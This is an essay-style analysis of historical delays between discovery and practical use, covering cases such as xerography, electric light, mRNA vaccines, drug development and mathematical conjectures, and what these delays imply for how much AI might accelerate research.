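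In 2008, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues traced medical treatments back from papers cited more than 1,000 times. The median time between the first description of a treatment and the highly cited paper about it was 24 years, according to *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011). In 2017, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones followed chains of citations from patents back to scientific papers. Of the papers cited at least once, they could link 80% to a later patent. Kellogg Insight gives the usual delay before a discovery proves useful as "a couple of decades".

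Mathematical conjectures have stayed open even longer. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed and settled them. The data fit a half-life of 117 years, so about half of a group of open conjectures would still be open 117 years later.

| Study | Sample | Start | End | Typical delay |
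|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilfillan | Important inventions | First thought | Working machine or patent | 176 years (mean) |
| Gilfillan | Important inventions | First serious work | Important use | About 50 years (mean) |
| Enos | 35 products and processes | Conception in roughly commercial form | First commercial use | 13.6 years (mean), 8 (median) |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis | Treatments in very highly cited papers | First description | Highly cited paper | 24 years (median) |
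| Ahmadpoor and Jones | Papers with links to patents | Scientific discovery | Practical use in a patent | A couple of decades |
| Bergal | Conjectures on Wikipedia | Conjecture posed | Proof or disproof | 117 years (half-life) |

Averaging these figures makes no sense because they cover different parts of an invention's life. Morris and colleagues had the same difficulty within medicine, where they found 23 papers that measured delays but could compare few of them. Three well-known estimates agree on 17 years, but each covers a different part of the process.

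Even for a single invention, the answer depends on the dates a researcher picks. *How Is Science Done?* has its own list of delays, and five of its inventions are also in Enos's:

| Invention | Enos | *How Is Science Done?* |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 1922 to 1935 (13 years) | 1907 to 1939 (32 years) |
| Self-winding watch | 1922 to 1928 (6 years) | 1923 to 1939 (16 years) |
| Xerography | 1937 to 1950 (13 years) | 1935 to 1950 (15 years) |
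| Nylon | 1928 to 1939 (11 years) | 1927 to 1939 (12 years) |
| Zipper | 1891 to 1918 (27 years) | 1883 to 1913 (30 years) |
| Average | 14 years | 21 years |

Using different dates for the same five inventions increases the average delay by half. A historian could also date the start of radar to 1904, when Christian Hülsmeyer patented a device that detected ships by radio. All these starting points are clear only in hindsight, because people at the time could not know which early attempts would lead to major inventions.

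Some delays were very short. The same list gives one month for the use of X-rays in medicine, from December 1895 to January 1896. Many physics laboratories already owned the equipment, and a doctor could see from a single picture that the technique worked.

### How the years divide in medicine

The studies that Morris and colleagues collected show roughly where the time goes in developing a new drug. One found that drugs reached the market an average of 28 years after the research that made them possible, with a range of 11 to 67 years. Another found 11.5 years between a compound's first synthesis and its US approval. A third found that clinical testing and approval took 7.5 years.

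If these samples were comparable, about 16.5 of the 28 years would have passed before anyone made the compound. The work between synthesis and the first tests in people would have taken another 4 years, and the clinical stage 7.5. An AI that made everything before synthesis instant would then make the whole process 2.4 times as fast. If it also eliminated the 4 years after synthesis, the process would be 3.7 times as fast.

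These figures are rough because the three samples differ. They also overstate the gain from AI, because the 16.5 years include experiments as well as thinking. But they show that clinical trials cannot explain most of the delay, although trials alone take long enough to rule out a tenfold gain.

More recent evidence gives a similar length for the clinical stage. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* examined 22 treatments that German cancer guidelines added between 2022 and 2024. On average, the treatments took about nine years to go from the start of the first human trial to a guideline recommendation.

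### Copiers, light bulbs and mRNA vaccines

Averages hide what people were doing during the delay. For well-documented inventions, historians can divide the time into waiting for ingredients, finding the idea, making it work, and adoption. The dates below are approximate, and the stages overlap:

| Stage | Xerography | Electric light | mRNA vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients arrive | 1777 to 1873 | 1800 to the 1870s | 1961 to the 2010s |
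| Someone has the idea | 1935 to 1938 | By 1841 | Around 1990 |
| People make it work | 1938 to 1959 | 1841 to 1879 | 1990 to 2020 |
| Adoption | 1960s | 1882 to the 1920s | 2021 |

Most office copiers use xerography. The machine electrically charges a plate and shines an image of the page on it. The light drains the charge except where the letters are dark, powder sticks to the remaining charge, and heat fixes the powder to paper. Georg Lichtenberg had made pictures from dust and static electricity in 1777, and in 1873 Willoughby Smith reported that selenium conducts electricity better in light. Chester Carlson, who worked in a company's patent department and was tired of copying documents by hand, combined such ideas in the 1930s. He and an assistant made their first copy in October 1938.

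More than twenty companies turned Carlson down. In 1944 the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organization in Ohio, agreed to develop the process, and its researchers found that selenium worked far better than the sulfur Carlson had used. A small company called Haloid, later Xerox, sold a clumsy first machine around 1950. The first copier that was easy to use came out in 1959.

The idea of electric light came decades before the parts needed to make it practical. Humphry Davy made a strip of platinum glow with a battery in 1802, and Frederick de Moleyns patented a light bulb in 1841. But filaments burned out quickly because pumps left too much air in the bulb, and batteries were too expensive for ordinary lighting. A much better vacuum pump appeared in 1865, followed by practical generators. Joseph Swan and Thomas Edison both had working carbon-filament lamps by 1879, about a year after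 Edison began serious work on them. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but only about half of American homes had electricity by the mid-1920s.

The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 took 30 years counting from a 1990 experiment in mice, or 11 months counting from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. In the 1990 experiment, researchers injected mice with mRNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, and the mice's muscles made the protein it encoded. Injected mRNA also set off a harmful immune reaction, which Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman learned to prevent in 2005 by altering one of the mRNA's building blocks. Other researchers developed tiny fatty capsules to carry mRNA into cells, and a way to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape. Chinese scientists published the new coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna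 had a vaccine design within two days. Testing and production took nearly all of the next 11 months.

Counting from 2020, AI could have saved at most two days by designing the vaccine faster. Counting from 1990, it might have saved years, because Karikó and Weissman's chemical change and the fatty capsules also had to be discovered. People who waited for an ingredient were usually waiting for someone else to find an idea and test it, so AI that sped up all this earlier work would shorten the wait. However, each ingredient needed its own slow experiments, so testing also limits how fast the ingredients could be developed.

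### What faster ideas would have saved Carlson

Xerography's dates are clear enough for the slow-stage arithmetic known as Amdahl's law. From 1935 to 1959, Carlson took about 3 years to find and demonstrate the idea and 6 to find a backer, and development took another 15:

| What goes faster | Idea | Backer | Development | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 years | 6 years | 15 years | 24 years | None |
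| Idea becomes instant | 0 | 6 years | 15 years | 21 years | 1.1 times |
| Development becomes 10 times as fast | 3 years | 6 years | 1.5 years | 10.5 years | 2.3 times |
| Both | 0 | 6 years | 1.5 years | 7.5 years | 3.2 times |
| Both, with a backer at once | 0 | 0 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 16 times |

If ideas and development were fast, Carlson's search for a backer would take up 80% of the remaining time. He needed a backer because development was expensive, not because of any limit in physics. AI that made development cheap enough for a single inventor might have removed most of this delay. But companies could be as skeptical of AI's inventions as they were of Carlson's, especially if thousands of proposals arrived at once.

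The table starts in 1935 and leaves out the 62 years after Smith's report on selenium. Nineteenth-century offices had much less paper to copy, and nobody yet knew how to make the thin selenium films that good copiers needed, so a lack of insight may not explain that gap.

### Ideas that came late

The bicycle is the best-known example of an invention that seems to have come too late. Karl von Drais built a two-wheeled wooden machine in 1817, which riders pushed along with their feet. Pedals became common only in the 1860s, and the modern design with a chain came in 1885. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, found that poor roads and weak materials explain part of the delay. He also found that inventors had spent years trying to build a human-powered carriage before Drais thought of building something more like a mechanical horse.

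Crawford later proposed a stricter test for calling an invention late. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (The Roots of Progress), he argues that a delay is surprising only if it continues long after the invention is technically possible and reliable enough to use, and someone is willing to pay for it. Early threshing machines, for example, broke down too often to meet this test, and early computing machines were too slow.

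Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) gives randomized clinical trials as an example of an idea that could have come much earlier. A trial needs patients, two treatments and some way of drawing lots. In a book published in 1648, the physician Jan Baptist van Helmont proposed drawing lots to compare treatments. The first well-known randomized trial of a drug, which tested streptomycin against tuberculosis, came 300 years later, in 1948. Physicians apparently saw no need to test treatments they already believed in.

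The same post reports on a wider search by the writer Brian Potter, who used Claude to check whether each of many inventions could have come earlier and found that most could not. If he is right, a lack of ingredients delayed most inventions more than a lack of insight did.

Scientific papers can also go unnoticed for years before they become important. Researchers call such papers *sleeping beauties*, and in 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues devised a score for how strongly a paper fits this pattern. They draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they take the gap between the line and the actual number of citations, divide it by that number (or by 1 if there were none), and add up the results. If a paper gets no citations until its fifth year after publication, when it gets ten, the line passes through 2,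 4, 6 and 8 in the four years between, and these add up to a score of 20. A paper whose citations rose along the line would score 0.

A paper can get a high score because its usefulness depended on a later discovery or because people missed its importance. In 1958 William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a recipe for graphite oxide, which few people needed until physicists isolated graphene in 2004 and chemists wanted a cheap way to make it. Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity in peas is closer to a missed insight, because biologists could have repeated his experiments at any time before three botanists rediscovered his results in 1900. *Relying on recent and temporally dispersed science predicts breakthrough inventions* (2021) links breakthroughs to patents that draw on both recent and older science, as one would expect if old results often become useful only when combined with newer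 ones.

Some ideas come long after the knowledge they need is available. The unit distance counterexample was one of these late ideas, because most of the theorems it needed were already in print. People who see creativity as the bottleneck can cite late ideas as evidence that insight is scarce, while those who expect a fast take-off can cite them as evidence that existing knowledge holds many combinations for AI to find. Both could be right, since a scarcity of human insight would leave more for AI to find.

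A rule from the study of queues gives a rough estimate of how many major ideas are possible but not yet found. If ten customers an hour enter a shop and each stays half an hour, there are about five in the shop at any time. Likewise, if ten major ideas became possible each year and each waited 20 years for someone to find it, about 200 would be waiting now, or 20 years' worth of discovery at the usual pace. If AI found them all in five years, along with the 50 that became possible in the meantime, discovery would be five times as fast as usual.

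This stock alone could sustain a tenfold pace for a decade only if ideas had waited 90 years on average. Potter's result suggests the true average is much lower, but his search could include only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it missed any idea still waiting. Each idea AI found could also become an ingredient for others, which would refill the stock faster than people ever did.

### Why past delays are a weak guide

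Elapsed time exaggerates how much work an invention took. Enos counts 13 years for fluid cracking, a way of making gasoline with powdered catalyst, from the first patent application in 1929 to the opening of the first plant in 1942. But most of the development work took place in the last five years, when a group of oil companies wanted to avoid a rival's patents. *Scientific Discovery and Rate of Invention*, from the same 1962 volume, warned that the number of inventions completed in a period is an imperfect measure of the work people did in it.

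Many problems also stayed open because hardly anyone tried to solve them. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Terence Tao said AI was very good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, which people find tedious. He warned that its successes came amid "a big sea of unreported failures". But neglect cannot explain every success. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem that Timothy Gowers had spent considerable time on.

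These points suggest that past delays exaggerate how long discovery has to take. But leaving out failures makes discovery look faster than it is. Enos chose his oil-refining processes because they succeeded, and the 24-year median in medicine covers only treatments that became famous. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* describes an earlier study in which Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed 101 highly promising findings from basic research. Only a quarter had led to a clinical trial after 20 years, according to *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*. If a quarter of the remaining findings reached trials every 20 years, half of the total would get there after about 48 years, but many never will because the treatments don't work.

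Faster research would not turn these failures into successes. It could reveal them sooner, though, which would free money and laboratories for other ideas.

Records of past inventions can also create a false impression that invention is speeding up. In Enos's list, the 13 inventions conceived before 1900 took 23 years on average, and the 9 conceived after 1930 took only 7. But the study was published in 1962, so it leaves out any idea from 1940 that needed more than 22 years to succeed.

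Many studies count the time an invention takes to be adopted as part of the delay. Gross et al. (2018) found that energy technologies took from 20 to almost 70 years to go from invention to widespread use. The Mind Works' *It takes long from invention to commercialization* cites a British review of 14 innovations that put the average at 39 years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects even software to take 20 years or more to reach mass use. These delays affect when people benefit from an invention, but they do not limit how many inventions the world makes in a year. Discovery could therefore accelerate quickly while daily life changed much more slowly.

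Godin quotes Ogburn's view in 1937 that such delays had an advantage because they gave governments enough time "for study and planning". A fast take-off would leave governments less time, at least for inventions that spread quickly.

### Forecasts that failed in mathematics

Forecasters could use mathematics to check their base rates in 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous questions, the Millennium Prize problems, and six were still open at the start of the year. An Asia Times article written while all six were open described them as seeming completely out of reach for AI.

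A half-life of 117 years means an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in a given year. This chance doesn't depend on how long the problem has been open, so the age of the Riemann hypothesis was no reason to expect a long wait. For six problems, the chance that at least one would be resolved during 2026 was about 3.5%, and the chance that two or more would be was about one in 2,000. AI helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in September and to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

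Forecasters had already allowed for some help from AI. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, about three times the base rate. Prediction markets also gave low odds of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Tao suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, which is optimistic by historical standards, since the base rate implies only a 13% chance of a proof by then.

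One surprise is evidence against the method behind a 10% forecast, though it does not prove the forecast was unreasonable, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Someone who had said 50% would have given the outcome five times the probability, and 2026 brought many other surprises in mathematics. For example, the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October fully or partly solved 372 of about 4,000 problems (roughly 9%). Settling that share at the historical rate for famous conjectures would take about 16 years, but the comparison is loose because most of the problems were less famous and people might have solved them sooner.

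The base rate for conjectures was never very firm. Bergal warns that people may remember old conjectures better if someone solved them, and that especially hard ones may become more famous. Famous conjectures have also stood for very different lengths of time. According to the Indian Express' *When machines do math*, one by Leonhard Euler stood for nearly 180 years and Fermat's Last Theorem for about 350. Above all, the half-life describes a period when few people did all the work. Once AI multiplied the number of attempts, there was no longer any reason to expect the same rate.

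The forecasters surprised by the Riemann proof may have underestimated people as well as AI. According to Understanding AI, Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge and Claude finished theirs. Mathematicians are still checking Masullo's draft. If it is correct, AI brought the proof forward by months at most, not decades. The case would then be much weaker evidence for a fast take-off, although Masullo's work would not explain the hundreds of other results.

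### Why medicine and engineering may be slower

In July, Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. Fortune (2026) reports that the result came out on a Sunday and others had verified it by the next morning in London. Mathematicians could confirm it without a factory, patients or a backer. Almost all of the 87 years had gone into finding the counterexample, so a faster search could shorten almost the entire delay.

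We can therefore learn a lot from the Riemann and Navier–Stokes results about how quickly AI can shorten the search for an idea, but much less about the other stages. In medicine, a tenfold speed-up would cut the 28 years between enabling research and market to less than three. Even if everything before the clinical stage took no time, the 7.5 years of trials and approval would still have to shrink by nearly two thirds.

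The COVID-19 vaccines show that trials can go much faster, but they had unusual advantages. The virus was so widespread that trials quickly collected enough infections to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. Governments also paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. A trial of a drug meant to slow Alzheimer's disease has to follow patients long enough to see a difference in their decline, often 18 months or more. More money cannot shorten that wait, but a drug with a much larger effect or a reliable early sign that the drug was working could.

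Engineering falls between mathematics and medicine in how much AI could speed it up. Some of the 15 years of work on xerography went into searching for materials and fixing designs. AI and automated laboratories could do both faster, and engineers can test a copier thousands of times in a week. Developing a new kind of power plant is harder to speed up, because engineers may have to build one and run it for years before they know how its parts wear.
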